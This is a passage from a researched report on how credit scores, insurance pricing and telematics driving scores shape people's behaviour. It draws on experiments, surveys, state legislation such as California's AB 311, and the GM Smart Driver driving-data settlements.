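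A survey a year into the experiment gives some idea of why people changed, though only 3,511 borrowers answered, and they had higher scores than those who didn't. In the control group, over 90% correctly identified all but one of the credit habits as good or bad. The emails had no measurable effect on knowledge of good habits, but they made people less likely to overestimate their own scores. Homonoff and colleagues estimate that this accounts for between a quarter and a half of the fall in late payments. At least in this group, people seem to have already known the standard and learned from the emails that they weren't meeting it.

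They may also have needed to learn it only once. A separate group of 37,393 borrowers received only three emails. A year after the emails stopped, their payments and scores did not differ significantly from those of people who were still getting them. One explanation is that people set up something like automatic payments and then forgot about it. By the end of the second year, the effect on late payments was no longer statistically significant, although most of the gain in scores remained.

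In a March 2018 draft, Homonoff and colleagues highlighted a rise of 0.3 percentage points, from about 76%, in the share of borrowers with at least one revolving account, usually a credit card. They called this an important step towards establishing a credit history. By July 2019 they had corrected for testing many outcomes, which produces some differences by chance, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. They moved it to an appendix that October. The abstract of the version they published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2021 reports fewer late payments and higher scores but doesn't mention new accounts. FICO's own account of the experiment, *Credit Knowledge is Power*, still lists establishing a credit history among the benefits.

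The correction matters because opening a card is the least prudent part of the standard advice. The experiment provides good evidence that seeing a score leads some people to pay on time, but only weak evidence that it leads them to take out more credit. The people who paid on time weren't gaming the score, since lenders want to prevent late payment.

The 0.7 points measure the effect of a lender drawing attention to a score, not the total influence of credit scores on behavior. Everyone in the control group also had a score and stood to pay more for credit if it fell, and nobody has a comparable group of Americans who live without scores. Homonoff and colleagues also saw only what lenders report to the bureaus. They acknowledge that borrowers might have protected their scores at the expense of savings or other parts of their finances that the files don't cover.

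### Cutting back to protect a score

*Good Score, Empty Cupboard*, published in January 2026 by the Centre for Responsible Credit, a campaigning charity, combines 30 interviews with a representative British survey of about 3,400 adults on low to middle incomes. Among respondents who used credit, 32% said they had "cut back on day-to-day expenses to preserve" their scores. The charity estimates that this amounts to 6.3 million people.

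People who checked their credit score often were more likely to say they had cut back. Of those who looked more than once a week, 52% said so, and the link remained after the charity allowed for age, income and whether people rented or owned their homes. The share was 55% among people using credit to pay off other debts.

In interviews with the Centre for Responsible Credit, some people said that their credit score affected their self-esteem and that they used it to judge their financial decisions. Half of the 30 interviewees had been in financial difficulty in the past year, and some regularly borrowed to pay for essentials, yet none reported defaulting on a credit agreement. The charity suspects that they were falling behind on household bills instead. The people whose score affected their self-esteem fit Nguyen's account. But many interviewees regarded access to credit as vital, and it's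 rational to protect a score if you may need a credit card to buy next month's groceries.

These findings are weaker evidence than the American experiment. People reported their own behavior and motives, so it is hard to know whether someone who spent less did so for the sake of their credit score or because money was short. People who are worried about money may check their scores more often and also cut back more, so frequent checking may not cause the cutbacks. The survey question referred to "day-to-day expenses", which could mean food or takeaway coffee, so it doesn't establish the claim in Big Issue's headline, *Millions of Brits are going without food and heating*.

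StepChange's *Credit score barrier to seeking help with debt* (2026), a press release from a British debt charity, reports a survey in which three-quarters of borrowers said they would not ask their lender for help. The charity's explanation is that most people are unsure whether asking would harm their score, and it blames an "industry-promoted fixation on credit scores". People might also stay silent because they are embarrassed or expect a refusal. The survey also found that 17% thought getting independent debt advice would damage their score and 30% didn't know. StepChange says it has no effect, so people appear to be acting on a false belief about how scores work.

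The score apps ClearScore, Credit Karma and Experian also act as credit brokers, so customers who check their scores see offers of loans and cards. In the survey, 55% had received such offers or suggestions from their score provider, and about half of those felt encouraged to borrow more than they could afford. Among people who took up an offer, around one in five saw their total debt rise within six months. Apps that make money when people borrow have an objective quite separate from accurate prediction, and they use scores and alerts to bring people back.

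The big score providers don't appear to have responded publicly to the findings in any detail. The closest to an opposing view is FICO's advice, in its account of the American experiment, that all consumers should check their scores regularly. Both views could be right for different people. Checking a score can help a 25-year-old who has forgotten a payment, but someone who can't afford both the credit card bill and the heating may be worse off for being reminded that only the card payment counts towards the score.

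### Buying a stranger's record

Fair Isaac had long feared that people would game its scores, and in at least one case they did. Cardholders can add an authorized user, who may spend on the account without being responsible for the debt, as parents often do for their children. The account's history can then appear in the authorized user's own credit file, so someone new to credit can benefit from years of another person's punctual payments. Brokers began selling this benefit. For a fee, they arrange for a stranger with an old, well-managed card to add the customer to the account, usually without letting the customer spend anything. The customer's score can rise even though their ability to repay hasn't changed.

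In 2007 Fair Isaac announced that its next formula would ignore authorized-user accounts. That would have stopped the trade, but it would also have hurt people who had built their credit on a spouse's card, and American rules against credit discrimination protect the use of spouses' shared accounts. The company reversed its decision the next year, saying it had found a way to reduce the benefit of bought accounts instead. This is a guardrail in Slee's sense. A parent's card and a stranger's card can put identical data in a credit file, so Fair Isaac had to decide which relationships should count to keep its predictions accurate.

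### The score outside lending

A low credit score affects more than loans. Kiviat lists landlords, utilities and hospitals among the other users of scores, and employers look at the credit reports behind them. A person who falls behind on a loan may therefore pay a larger deposit on an apartment and face more suspicion from an employer. Rules originally based on one industry's losses now affect much of a household's life, and people can't escape them by giving up credit, because having no score is a disadvantage too. On the working test, credit scoring has serious consequences, covers most adults and is very hard to leave.

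Insurance is the largest of these extensions. Fair Isaac introduced credit-based insurance scores in the early 1990s. These scores use much the same records as an ordinary credit score but weigh them to predict insurance claims. NAIC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2026), a guide from the association of state insurance regulators, cites Fair Isaac's estimate that about 95% of car insurers and 85% of home insurers use them where states allow it. The Consumer Federation of America (2023), an advocacy group, found that drivers with poor credit paid 115% more for car insurance than drivers with excellent credit.

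*Pricing Protection* (Blonz, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined 70 million home insurance policies. Homeowners in the bottom fifth of credit scores paid about $550 a year more than those in the top fifth for the same coverage, a gap equal to 24% of the average premium. Differences in location and disaster risk did not explain the gap. Credit scores affected premiums about as much as disaster risk did.

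Why would a missed card payment have anything to do with a damaged roof? Blonz and colleagues break an insurer's expected cost into three parts:

expected claim = chance of damage × cost of the damage × chance that the owner files a claim

Suppose two houses each have a 5% chance of suffering $10,000 of damage in a year. The insurer expects to pay $500 if the owner is certain to file a claim for the damage, but only $400 if the owner has savings and would file 80% of the time. The first owner costs 25% more to insure, although the houses are equally safe. Blonz and colleagues find some evidence that this difference in filing helps explain why people with low credit scores pay more for home insurance. Claims are more frequent in ZIP codes with lower average scores, and people with low scores pay more per dollar of predicted disaster damage. Neglected maintenance seems a less likely cause,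 since the price gap is just as visible among new homes. If the filing explanation is right, people with low scores pay part of the surcharge because they can't afford to repair the damage themselves.

Washington State's insurance regulator banned credit-based pricing for about a year before a court overturned the ban in 2022. During the ban, homeowners with low credit scores paid around $175 a year less, and those with high scores paid around $100 more. The price gap between the two groups shrank by about 70%, then quickly returned after the ban ended.

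This is good evidence that insurers use credit to sort customers, but not that doing so changes how customers behave. Blonz and colleagues found that the ban had no effect on mortgage delinquency, which might have risen if fear of a higher premium had been keeping homeowners punctual. But a one-year ban is a weak test, and many consumers can't respond to the incentive because, as the regulators' association notes, they don't know insurers look at their credit. Credit-based pricing may also weaken homeowners' incentive to protect their houses against storms, because their premiums depend so heavily on credit.

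### What lawmakers would and wouldn't accept

State legislators and regulators have argued about credit-based insurance scores for more than two decades. Kiviat's *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019) studies those arguments. It draws on thousands of pages of documents and 28 hours of testimony, according to a summary in The Society Pages. The insurance industry defended the scores as "actuarially fair", meaning that insurers can fairly base prices on any information that predicts claims.

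Policymakers didn't think it was enough that credit predicted insurance claims. They wanted to know why it did, and whether the people who paid more had done anything wrong. They objected when the scores didn't match their own ideas of good and bad behavior, and when a low score probably resulted from something outside a person's control. The opacity of the formula bothered them less than its failure to separate irresponsible people from unlucky ones. The American public reacted similarly in Kiviat's later survey.

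Most states responded by making exceptions. In 2003 the National Conference of Insurance Legislators adopted a model law, which about half the states later used, according to Life Insurance International. The model law bars insurers from refusing, canceling or declining to renew a policy solely because of credit information, and requires them to tell customers when their credit has counted against them. It also encourages insurers to make allowances for "extraordinary life events" such as a catastrophic illness. Other versions of the exception mention the death of a spouse or child.

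The exceptions make the system less harsh, but they also imply that a low score is a fair judgment on anyone without a good excuse. A widow can ask her insurer to disregard the bills she missed after her husband's death, because people don't generally blame her for missing them. Someone who has been poor for years has no such event to point to, even though their low score may reflect low pay or a lack of relatives who could help in an emergency. Lawmakers made insurers more accountable for how they use the scores, but left the scoring formula largely to the companies that write it.

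A few states have gone further and banned credit-based insurance pricing. The Consumer Federation of America counted three that prohibited it for car insurance in 2023: California, Hawaii and Massachusetts. For home insurance, Blonz and colleagues list California, Maryland and Massachusetts. Norman and Nagy (2026) also counted three states with a home insurance ban in April 2026, in *4 Reasons Why We Should Ban the Use of Credit Scores*, a commentary for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform.

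Longer lists include states with partial restrictions. Experian's *Which States Restrict the Use of Credit Scores in Determining Insurance Rates?* adds Michigan, Oregon and Utah as states with strict limits. Michigan is hard to classify. The Miami Herald reports that insurers there can't set rates by credit score but may use it to decide which installment plans to offer, yet the consumer groups leave Michigan off their lists of bans. In January 2024 the NAIC also listed Nevada, but Nevada's pandemic rule only stopped insurers from raising rates because of changes in a customer's credit report, and it was due to expire that May. The newsletter Briefs reports that legislators in Iowa, New York, Oklahoma and Pennsylvania have proposed broader bans.

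A ban leaves insurers looking for other ways to tell customers apart. For car insurance, an obvious one is a record of how the customer drives.

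## Car insurance priced by driving scores

Telematics means recording how people drive, using a plug-in device, a phone app or the car's own electronics. It lets an insurer base part of the price on a customer's braking and speed, instead of relying entirely on facts such as age, address and credit history. By 2017, insurers with more than 60% of the American car insurance market offered some form of monitoring, as Jin and Vasserman report in *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021).

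The evidence on car insurance priced by driving scores is among the strongest in this field, because a driver can respond to a score on the next trip and the insurer can check its claims records to see whether the response made anyone safer.

### From a trip to a premium

For *From Actuarial to Behavioural Valuation*, Cevolini and Esposito (2022) interviewed executives at Italian insurers and analysts at the software firms that work with them. The insurers still start by pricing groups. Suppose an insurer expects 10% of 40-year-olds in Milan who drive a Fiat Panda and have never had an accident to make a claim next year. Driving data helps it work out which of these drivers are riskier than the rest. The driving score therefore only adjusts the conventional price.

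Analysts build the score by working backwards from crashes. One software provider said that it looks at what drivers did just before a crash, and that it can use 91 days of monitoring to predict which behavior is likely to lead to a crash in the next 90 days. *Data Mining of Telematics Data* (2023), for example, found that drivers made more claims if they changed speed sharply, reached higher top speeds, drove more at night or braked harshly more often.

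Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, describe what happened to customers of one large American insurer:

1. A new customer who agreed to monitoring got up to 10% off immediately and plugged a small device into the car.
2. The device recorded every trip and beeped whenever the driver braked hard. At the end of each day the customer received a score.
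3. After 75 days the insurer updated the discount. The customer could then return the device or keep it for up to 26 weeks.
4. The insurer set a permanent discount of up to 25%. The average was 12%, or about $13 a month on a typical premium of $112.

Customers knew roughly what to do, but the company kept its formula secret, so they couldn't tell how much each change would help. Soleymanian and colleagues found that miles driven and hard brakes accounted for about 60% of the variation in daily scores. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied likewise told customers that it tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, but not how much each one counted.

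The insurer that Soleymanian and colleagues studied never raised a driver's price because of a bad score, but other insurers do. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* says a safe driver might save as much as 30% or 40%. But in Maryland, 31% of drivers who joined a driving-score program paid less, 45% paid the same and 24% paid more, according to state figures in Insurify's *Last Holdout*. Increases reached 42.5%, and no driver appears to have received a discount of 40% or more.

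### What drivers can and can't change

Some of the inputs measure how carefully a person drives. Others depend heavily on where they live and when they work.

| Input | What the driver can do | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Leave more room and look further ahead | Heavy traffic on the usual route |
| Speed | Slow down | How much of the driving is on highways |
| Phone use | Put the phone away | Jobs that send instructions by phone, such as delivery work |
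| Distance | Skip or combine some trips | The distance to work and the lack of a bus |
| Night driving | Move some trips to daytime | Night shifts |

A hospital cleaner who drives home at 2 a.m. may be at greater risk than someone who drives home at 5 p.m., so the insurer has a reason to charge more. But the cleaner can't stop driving at night without changing jobs. Like the Dutch surcharge on house numbers, a charge for night driving puts the cleaner in a more expensive group without changing their behavior.

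The results of Soleymanian and colleagues' study were largely consistent with the table. Drivers braked hard less often, but their daily mileage, which averaged 27 miles, did not fall. Drivers under 35 drove almost a mile a day more. The researchers suggest that braking is easier to change than the need to commute. But they also cite earlier work estimating that insurance priced directly by the mile would probably reduce driving by about 10%. People have much less reason to cut their mileage when it is only one of many factors in a secret formula.

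Charging by distance can also overstate the risk of long commutes. *Data Mining of Telematics Data* found that expected claims rise less than proportionally with distance, so someone who drives twice as far is less than twice as likely to make a claim.

### Six months with a beeping device

Soleymanian and colleagues had records on 135,540 people in 15 states who asked the insurer for a quote between March 2012 and November 2014. About 30% of them (40,527) joined the monitoring program. For participants, the researchers also had the daily score, mileage and number of hard brakes for as long as the device stayed in the car.

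On average, participants braked hard 5.5 times a day in the first week and fewer than 3 times a day in the last. Part of that drop reflects who left rather than a change in driving, because more than a third of participants left early, and those who left soon after seeing their updated discount tended to have lower scores. To correct for this, the researchers compared each driver with the same driver's first week, and found that by week 26 the average driver braked hard about 0.6 fewer times a day. That is only 11% of 5.5, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's headline figure of a 21% reduction, so the size of the change is less clear than its direction.

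Most of the improvement came in the first six weeks, and it didn't wear off while the device was in the car. The study compares weeks of monitored driving, so it could understate the effect, because people who knew they were being recorded may have driven more carefully from the first day. But it has no braking records for unmonitored drivers, so it can't show how much participants would have changed anyway. It also can't show how the 70% who declined would have responded.

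Drivers may have improved because of the money or because of the beeping. Participants saved more in the four states with "no-fault" laws, which make each insurer pay for its own customers' injuries. Premiums there averaged $131 a month, compared with $102 elsewhere. Scores started at about 62 in both groups of states and rose by an average of 5.7 points in the no-fault states and 4.6 points in the others. This suggests that money mattered, but the four states may differ from the other eleven in many other ways. The version published in 2019, *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, reports only that incentives and negative feedback "correlate with" greater improvement.

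### Fewer claims, until the monitoring stops

Gentler braking is only a proxy for safety. Jin and Vasserman looked at claims, using data on more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. They focused on liability claims, which a driver's insurer pays when the driver is at least partly to blame for harming someone else. Drivers can't easily hide such accidents from their insurer to avoid a higher price, as they can when they scrape their own car against a wall.

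The insurer monitored only new customers who volunteered, and only during their first six months. Jin and Vasserman measured how these customers' claims changed once monitoring ended, then subtracted the change among customers who were never monitored. For every 1,000 drivers, monitoring prevented about 9 claims in six months, a reduction of 23%. Customers used the monitoring device for an average of 142 days, so the researchers estimate that a full six months of monitoring would reduce claims by about 30%. When they repeated the comparison in later periods, with nobody monitored, the two groups' claims changed by similar amounts, which makes it more likely that the end of monitoring, rather than another difference between the groups, caused the earlier jump in claims.

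Safe drivers were also more likely to volunteer. During the first six months, monitored drivers made about 14 fewer claims per 1,000 than similar drivers without a device. Improved driving accounts for 9 of those 14, or 64%, and the other 5 are because the volunteers were already safer drivers. An insurer that compared its monitored and unmonitored customers would overstate how much its program improved their driving.

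This is strong evidence that monitoring changes how people drive, and that this change prevents accidents. But the volunteers may have been unusually able to change their driving, so the effect on other drivers would probably be smaller. Jin and Vasserman also can't separate the effect of the discount from the effect of knowing one is being monitored.

Jin and Vasserman disagree with Soleymanian and colleagues about how long safer driving lasts. Jin and Vasserman found that claims went back up after the monitoring device was removed. Soleymanian and colleagues saw no backsliding over 26 weeks and concluded that people who learn to drive more safely keep it up, but they had no data from after the device was removed. Unless the two groups of drivers were very different, the better guess is that people drive carefully only while it counts toward their score.

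The score predicted claims even though drivers drove better while they were monitored. In the first six months after monitoring, a driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average made 29% more claims. Jin and Vasserman found no clear sign that some kinds of driver had improved more than others, and if nearly everyone drives better for a few months, careful drivers still score better than careless ones. The temporary improvement looks like gaming, since the insurer uses the score to set prices for years when nobody will be monitoring the driver. But driving well for six months does some good, unlike paying to be added to a stranger's credit card.

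### Does the penalty teach people not to brake?

Sometimes a driver should brake as hard as possible, for instance when a child runs into the road. A device that beeps and lowers the score at every hard brake could lead drivers to hesitate in such an emergency, or to go through a yellow light instead of stopping sharply, which would improve their scores but make their driving worse.

Insurers can reasonably answer that people who often brake hard are usually driving too fast or too close to the car in front. Damian Kevitt, founder of the road safety group Streets Are For Everyone, told Capitol Weekly that scoring encourages people to leave more space so they don't have to brake hard. A driver who responds this way becomes safer without hesitating to brake in an emergency.

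Neither driving study directly tests whether penalizing hard braking makes drivers slow to brake when they need to. Soleymanian and colleagues counted hard brakes without knowing which ones were necessary, so their data can't distinguish a driver who kept a better distance from one who braked too late. Jin and Vasserman's results are more reassuring. The insurer they studied penalized harsh braking, and its monitored customers still caused fewer accidents that led to claims. If the penalty had made many people slow to brake, claims should have risen. But the 30% reduction is a net figure, so the penalty could still have caused a small number of crashes.

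This evidence suggests that the worry may apply in rare cases but doesn't describe the overall effect well. An insurer could test it by scoring one random group of customers on braking and another only on speed and phone use, then comparing how often each group had collisions. It could also stop penalizing a hard brake when a camera or the car's sensors show that the driver was avoiding a collision.

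### From pricing drivers to coaching them

An insurer can reduce its claims costs by attracting careful drivers or by making its customers more careful. Cevolini and Esposito found that Italian insurers were becoming more interested in the customers they already had. In interviews conducted in late 2020 and early 2021, one company summed up its product plan for the year as "coaching".

Insurers used to hear from customers mainly when they bought a policy, renewed it or had an accident. With a phone app, an insurer can comment on every trip, pointing out where the driver sped or swerved and how the current score would affect the next discount. A phone can also detect that the driver is using it, which a black box fitted to the car can't do.

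An insurer that coaches its customers is deliberately trying to change how they drive. If it only wanted to price risk, any such change would be a side effect it didn't need, and it might even prefer its customers to stay predictable. One software provider hoped that drivers would "internalise that information and become safer themselves". This is close to what Nguyen calls value capture, although here the simplified value is safe driving, which most people already favor.

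Italian law requires insurers to give a discount to anyone who accepts telematics, and one executive said it could be as much as 25%. Customers bought telematics policies for the discount, especially in the south, where premiums are higher. Some then complained at renewal when their driving earned them a smaller discount. Another company gave up on telematics because its customers never downloaded the app.

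The insurers also couldn't say how well coaching worked. One had seen slightly fewer accidents, but the accidents were no less severe. Another said that most of its higher-risk customers had moved into safer categories, but that it couldn't tell whether they had learned something, feared a higher price or disliked being in the bad group. A software provider acknowledged that people behave better when someone is watching and that the effect fades, which fits what Jin and Vasserman found in the claims data.

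Cevolini and Esposito are more concerned about what coaching does to insurance itself. People originally bought insurance so they could take risks without being ruined. If every trip affects the price, a policy may make customers anxious, and they may avoid things they would otherwise have done. This is conjecture, since they spoke to insurers and not to policyholders. They also point out that prices still depend mostly on the traditional groups, so careful drivers continue to share the cost of other people's bad luck.

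Some life insurers have made behavior change part of the product from the start. Tanninen, Lehtonen and Ruckenstein (2020), in *Tracking lives, forging markets*, studied two Finnish policies that encourage customers to record their physical activity with a phone or wristband. One company offers health services as a bonus, and the other increases the payout for active customers. Finnish law shaped the design of both policies. It bars insurers from running activities unrelated to insurance, so a company that wants to collect activity data has to show that doing so helps manage risk. The two companies could show this only by claiming to change customers' habits. Tax rules also discouraged premium discounts, because the authorities might treat them as income. Both products are still ordinary life insurance, and the companies receive only limited data, such as an activity score, so it would be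 difficult for them to introduce the constantly changing personal premiums that critics fear.

### California's Assembly Bill 311

California is the only state that doesn't let insurers use telematics to set car insurance rates, according to CalMatters' *Proposal would allow drivers to trade personal data for potentially lower insurance* (2026). The reason is Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988. It requires car insurers to give the most weight to a customer's driving safety record, then to annual mileage, and then to years of driving experience. The elected insurance commissioner can approve other factors and must approve rates before insurers charge them.

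Voters never defined "driving safety record", but regulations dating from 1989 define it as the official record of traffic convictions and crashes for which the driver was mainly at fault. The California Legislature's *Consumer Driving Data Protection Act of 2026* (2026), or Assembly Bill 311, would have let drivers choose to have telematics data establish that record instead. A state appeals court had held in 2005 that only the commissioner could add optional pricing factors, so Assemblymember Tina McKinnor's bill reinterpreted a factor that was already mandatory. The bill still needed a two-thirds vote and had to further the purposes of Proposition 103.

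The July 2026 version contained many safeguards. Insurers would have needed written consent, and could not have required monitoring or penalized anyone who refused it. They could have used the data only to price car insurance, could not have sold it, and would have had to delete it within six months. Drivers could have appealed errors, and if the disputed trip data came from a phone app, the insurer would have had to accept the driver's correction.

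McKinnor argued that the bill would make streets safer, according to Insurance Journal's *California Bill to Let Insurers Use Driver Telematics Mulled by Legislature* (2026). Kevitt's group sponsored it, and the Personal Insurance Federation of California, a trade association, supported it. The bill's text openly presents steering drivers' behavior as a benefit, on the grounds that higher premiums for speeding and phone use discourage both.

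It also argues for telematics on grounds of fairness, because an official driving record depends partly on where the police look for offenders. It cites a 2022 study of several cities, which found that police stopped more drivers for speeding in neighborhoods with more non-white residents, even after allowing for how much people there sped. Speeding as measured by telematics had no correlation with a neighborhood's racial makeup. This is a good argument for measuring speed directly, but it doesn't show whether scores based on night driving or hard braking would be equally neutral.

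The opponents included the state's Department of Insurance. In *Driving data bill stalls…again*, the department told Capitol Weekly that insurers might escape responsibility for privacy violations by outside data companies, which it doesn't regulate. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group whose founder wrote Proposition 103, objected to the secrecy of telematics scores. Its executive director, Carmen Balber, said that the law requires companies to publish everything that goes into a rate, and that these scores are private by nature. She also warned that data brokers could identify drivers from their data even after companies removed the names.

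The bill quoted the Consumer Federation of America's 2021 paper on how to make telematics work for consumers. In a letter, the federation (2026) complained that lawmakers had used its name without adopting its main recommendations, which were to let the public examine the algorithms and to make insurers test whether the algorithms disadvantage protected groups. It also objected that the bill would dismantle California's Good Driver Discount. The bill would have preserved that discount for the first policy term, but after that an insurer could have used telematics to decide whether a driver kept it.

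On August 13, 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee shelved the bill, which killed it for the year. Senator Roger Niello, vice chair of the Senate Insurance Committee, thought cost was the likely reason. The Department of Insurance had estimated it would need 14 more staff and $2 million to $4 million a year. Kevitt said he didn't know what had happened. Supporters had expected to amend the bill on the Senate floor to satisfy the department.

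Much of the dispute was about accountability. California already uses insurance prices to influence how people drive, but traffic laws, police and courts set the standard for good driving, and voters elect the official who approves the prices. The bill would have kept that official in charge of rates but let private companies define good driving in formulas the public couldn't read. Its supporters could fairly reply that such formulas may identify dangerous drivers better than traffic tickets do.

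### How easily drivers can refuse

Most telematics programs currently fail the working test for governance because people can avoid them. In Soleymanian and colleagues' study, about 70% of new customers declined to join, and in Jin and Vasserman's study, only 10% to 20% of new customers completed the monitoring.

Drivers could come under pressure to accept monitoring even if it stays voluntary. If the safest drivers join for the discount, the rest are riskier on average, so the insurer raises their price. The safest of the remaining drivers then have a reason to join too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until insurers treat refusing to be monitored as a sign that someone is a bad risk.

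Jin and Vasserman found that it hadn't happened, for two reasons. Many people dislike monitoring enough to pass up a discount, and the researchers estimate the average customer would give up $93 to avoid it. Rival insurers also offered cheap policies without monitoring, so a company that charged extra for refusing would have lost customers. The protection therefore depends on competition and on enough people continuing to refuse monitoring.

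A ban on penalties for refusing monitoring, like the one in Assembly Bill 311, gives drivers limited protection. If an insurer raises its ordinary price by 10% and offers monitored drivers a discount that cancels the increase, drivers who refuse pay more even though nobody has formally penalized them. To prevent this, a regulator would have to watch the ordinary price as well as the discount, which is presumably why the bill made telematics discounts subject to the commissioner's approval. Drivers also can't refuse if a carmaker collects their data and sells it to insurers without their knowledge.

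## The General Motors driving data settlements

Federal and state regulators accuse General Motors (GM) of selling the driving records of millions of people without their knowledge. GM's Smart Driver program recorded how people drove and offered to help them improve. The regulators say GM also sold the records, with names attached, to two data brokers that rated drivers for insurers. GM has settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), with California, and with a group of 35 states and the District of Columbia. Most of the details come from the regulators' complaints, which nobody has tested at trial.

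### Help with safe driving

GM offered Smart Driver through OnStar, its connected-car service, which can call an ambulance after a crash or give directions. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) describes Smart Driver as a gamified app feature that gave drivers feedback on habits such as hard acceleration. GM told people who signed up that it would use their data to provide "insights on your driving behavior". In its California privacy notice, GM denied selling information about their behavior or location.

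GM was also looking for ways to make money from OnStar. According to the FTC's complaint, an executive told a 2015 investor conference that 4G connections greatly increased the amount of data GM could send to and collect from a car. But GM first had to get customers to enroll.

GM enrolled millions of drivers in Smart Driver between 2016 and 2024, according to *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (Ally Nguyen, 2026), an announcement from Oregon's Department of Justice. People typically got the offer when they bought a car. The FTC alleged that the sign-up process was confusing and misleading, and that some customers didn't know they were enrolled. Oregon alleged in its complaint that GM told 370,000 enrolled drivers they were not signed up, according to *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data* (Constantin, 2026). In a private lawsuit, drivers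 allege that GM threatened to withdraw OnStar services from customers who refused Smart Driver, according to a complaint on the law firm CPM Legal's website.

It can be hard to determine whether an individual driver knowingly enrolled. CarExpert's *GM sued by entire US state for selling customer data* mentions a driver, Chicco, who sued GM in Florida. OnStar said he had signed up voluntarily to get feedback on his driving, but he said he did not know how he had been enrolled.

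### From a hard brake to a higher premium

Smart Driver recorded speeding, sharp cornering, sudden braking and acceleration, seat belt use, when people made their trips, and whether they drove late at night. GM sold the data to Verisk Analytics and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, two consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals for companies such as lenders and insurers. They turned the data into driver ratings, which they sold to insurers.

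Oregon alleges that GM began selling data to Verisk in 2015 and signed a similar deal with LexisNexis in 2019, while California's attorney general says the sales to both brokers began in 2020. The deals gave GM a continuing interest in the ratings because it stood to earn more as the brokers kept receiving data and selling updates.

GM also ran an opt-in insurance discount program, which it said would share only anonymous data. The states allege that GM sold identifiable data on everyone in Smart Driver. Some of that data had nothing to do with rating drivers. GM sent LexisNexis precise locations, including where people parked, though LexisNexis didn't use them in its ratings. Verisk's contract barred GM from sending precise locations.

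GM made about $20 million from the sales. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that the states counted nearly 10.3 million people affected. If both figures cover the same drivers, GM earned roughly $2 per driver.

The effect on a single driver's premium could be much larger than that, though regulators describe it only in general terms. The FTC alleged that insurers used the brokers' reports to set rates and to deny coverage. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that some drivers paid higher premiums. One customer complained to GM, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company." These accounts are good reason to think the ratings cost some people money, but they don't show how many people or how much. Some careful drivers may have paid less.

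### How the sales came to light

Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, said the case began when someone requested a report of the data held about them and found location records in it, according to Kiowa County Press' *GM just paid a record penalty for breaking California privacy law*. In 2023 California's privacy agency asked GM how it used and shared driving data. The state's complaint alleges that GM told the agency about disclosures to emergency responders but not about the sales to the brokers.

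On March 11, 2024, the New York Times reported that insurers had raised some people's rates using data from GM. GM announced that it was halting the sales immediately. It ended Smart Driver less than two months later, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026).

GM had internal rules that should have prevented this. Its 2019 privacy policy required staff to tell customers how the company would use their information and to assess the risks of activities such as selling data. California's attorney general alleges that GM couldn't produce an assessment of its original decision to sell driving data to the two brokers.

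### Three settlements

| Settlement | Payment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, announced January 2025 and final a year later | None announced | No sharing of driving or location data with consumer reporting agencies for 5 years; consent and deletion duties for 20 years |
| California, May 2026 | $12.75 million | Consent for each unrelated use of the data; deletion of old data; privacy assessments |
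| 35 states and the District of Columbia, October 2026 | $220 million | Express consent before GM collects or shares driving and location data |

After taking public comments, the FTC finalized its proposed order without changes. The order also requires GM to let customers request a copy of their data and, where the car has the necessary technology, turn off the collection of precise locations. Once the five-year ban ends, GM can share driving data with consumer reporting agencies again if the driver has expressly agreed.

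California's settlement took effect through the Napa County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026). GM has 180 days to delete the driving data it kept, unless the customer agrees otherwise or an exception applies, such as pending litigation or safety research. It must also instruct dealers to let customers read the privacy notices themselves before enrolling them. *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, announced that GM would stop selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, but the judgment allows such sales when the customer consents. The FTC's summary of its own ban mentions no such exception.

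Oregon and Washington led the third and largest case. GM agreed to pay $220 million, about 11 times what it reportedly earned from the data. Howard's *GM warns of unlimited litigation threat for selling private customer data* reports that by the end of 2025 GM had also recorded $500 million in costs from investigations and lawsuits over Smart Driver. GM lost money by selling the data, though perhaps only because the sales were discovered.

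GM admitted no liability in the California judgment, which the court entered without deciding any question of fact or law. Constantin reports that GM also admitted no wrongdoing in the October settlement. A GM spokesperson said the settlement reinforced steps the company had already taken on privacy, and that GM was "committed to being clear about what information is used", according to *GM to Pay $220M to Settle Privacy Claims* (Stempel, 2026).

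The settlements with regulators did not end the drivers' private lawsuit, a proposed nationwide class action. GM argues that its user terms allowed the sharing, according to The Dispute Index's *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026), so the dispute is about what drivers agreed to. In April 2026, Judge Thomas Thrash let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers' Data* (2026).

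### Consent to an unexamined score

The settlements regulate what GM may collect, keep and share. They don't address what the ratings rewarded or whether they measured risk fairly.

The California judgment treats the data used to calculate a driving score, including hard braking, speeding, seat belt use and late-night driving, as personal data that GM generally needs consent to use. GM must also carry out "privacy-focused" assessments that cover its notices, its opt-outs, and whether each disclosure fits the purpose for which GM collected the data. It doesn't have to find out whether hard braking predicts crashes, or whether counting late-night trips penalizes people who work night shifts. The FTC's summary of its order and the terms the states announced in October also concern consent, collection and sharing.

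This gap is understandable. GM supplied the data, but the brokers that built the ratings and the insurers that set the prices were not parties to these settlements. The regulators were enforcing privacy and consumer protection laws, under which the central question was whether GM had misled its customers.

GM could comply with all three settlements and, after five years, sell the same kinds of data for the same kinds of ratings, as long as the customers had agreed. Those customers would know that an insurer might see their driving record, but they might still not know how much a hard brake would cost them or whether it should cost them anything.

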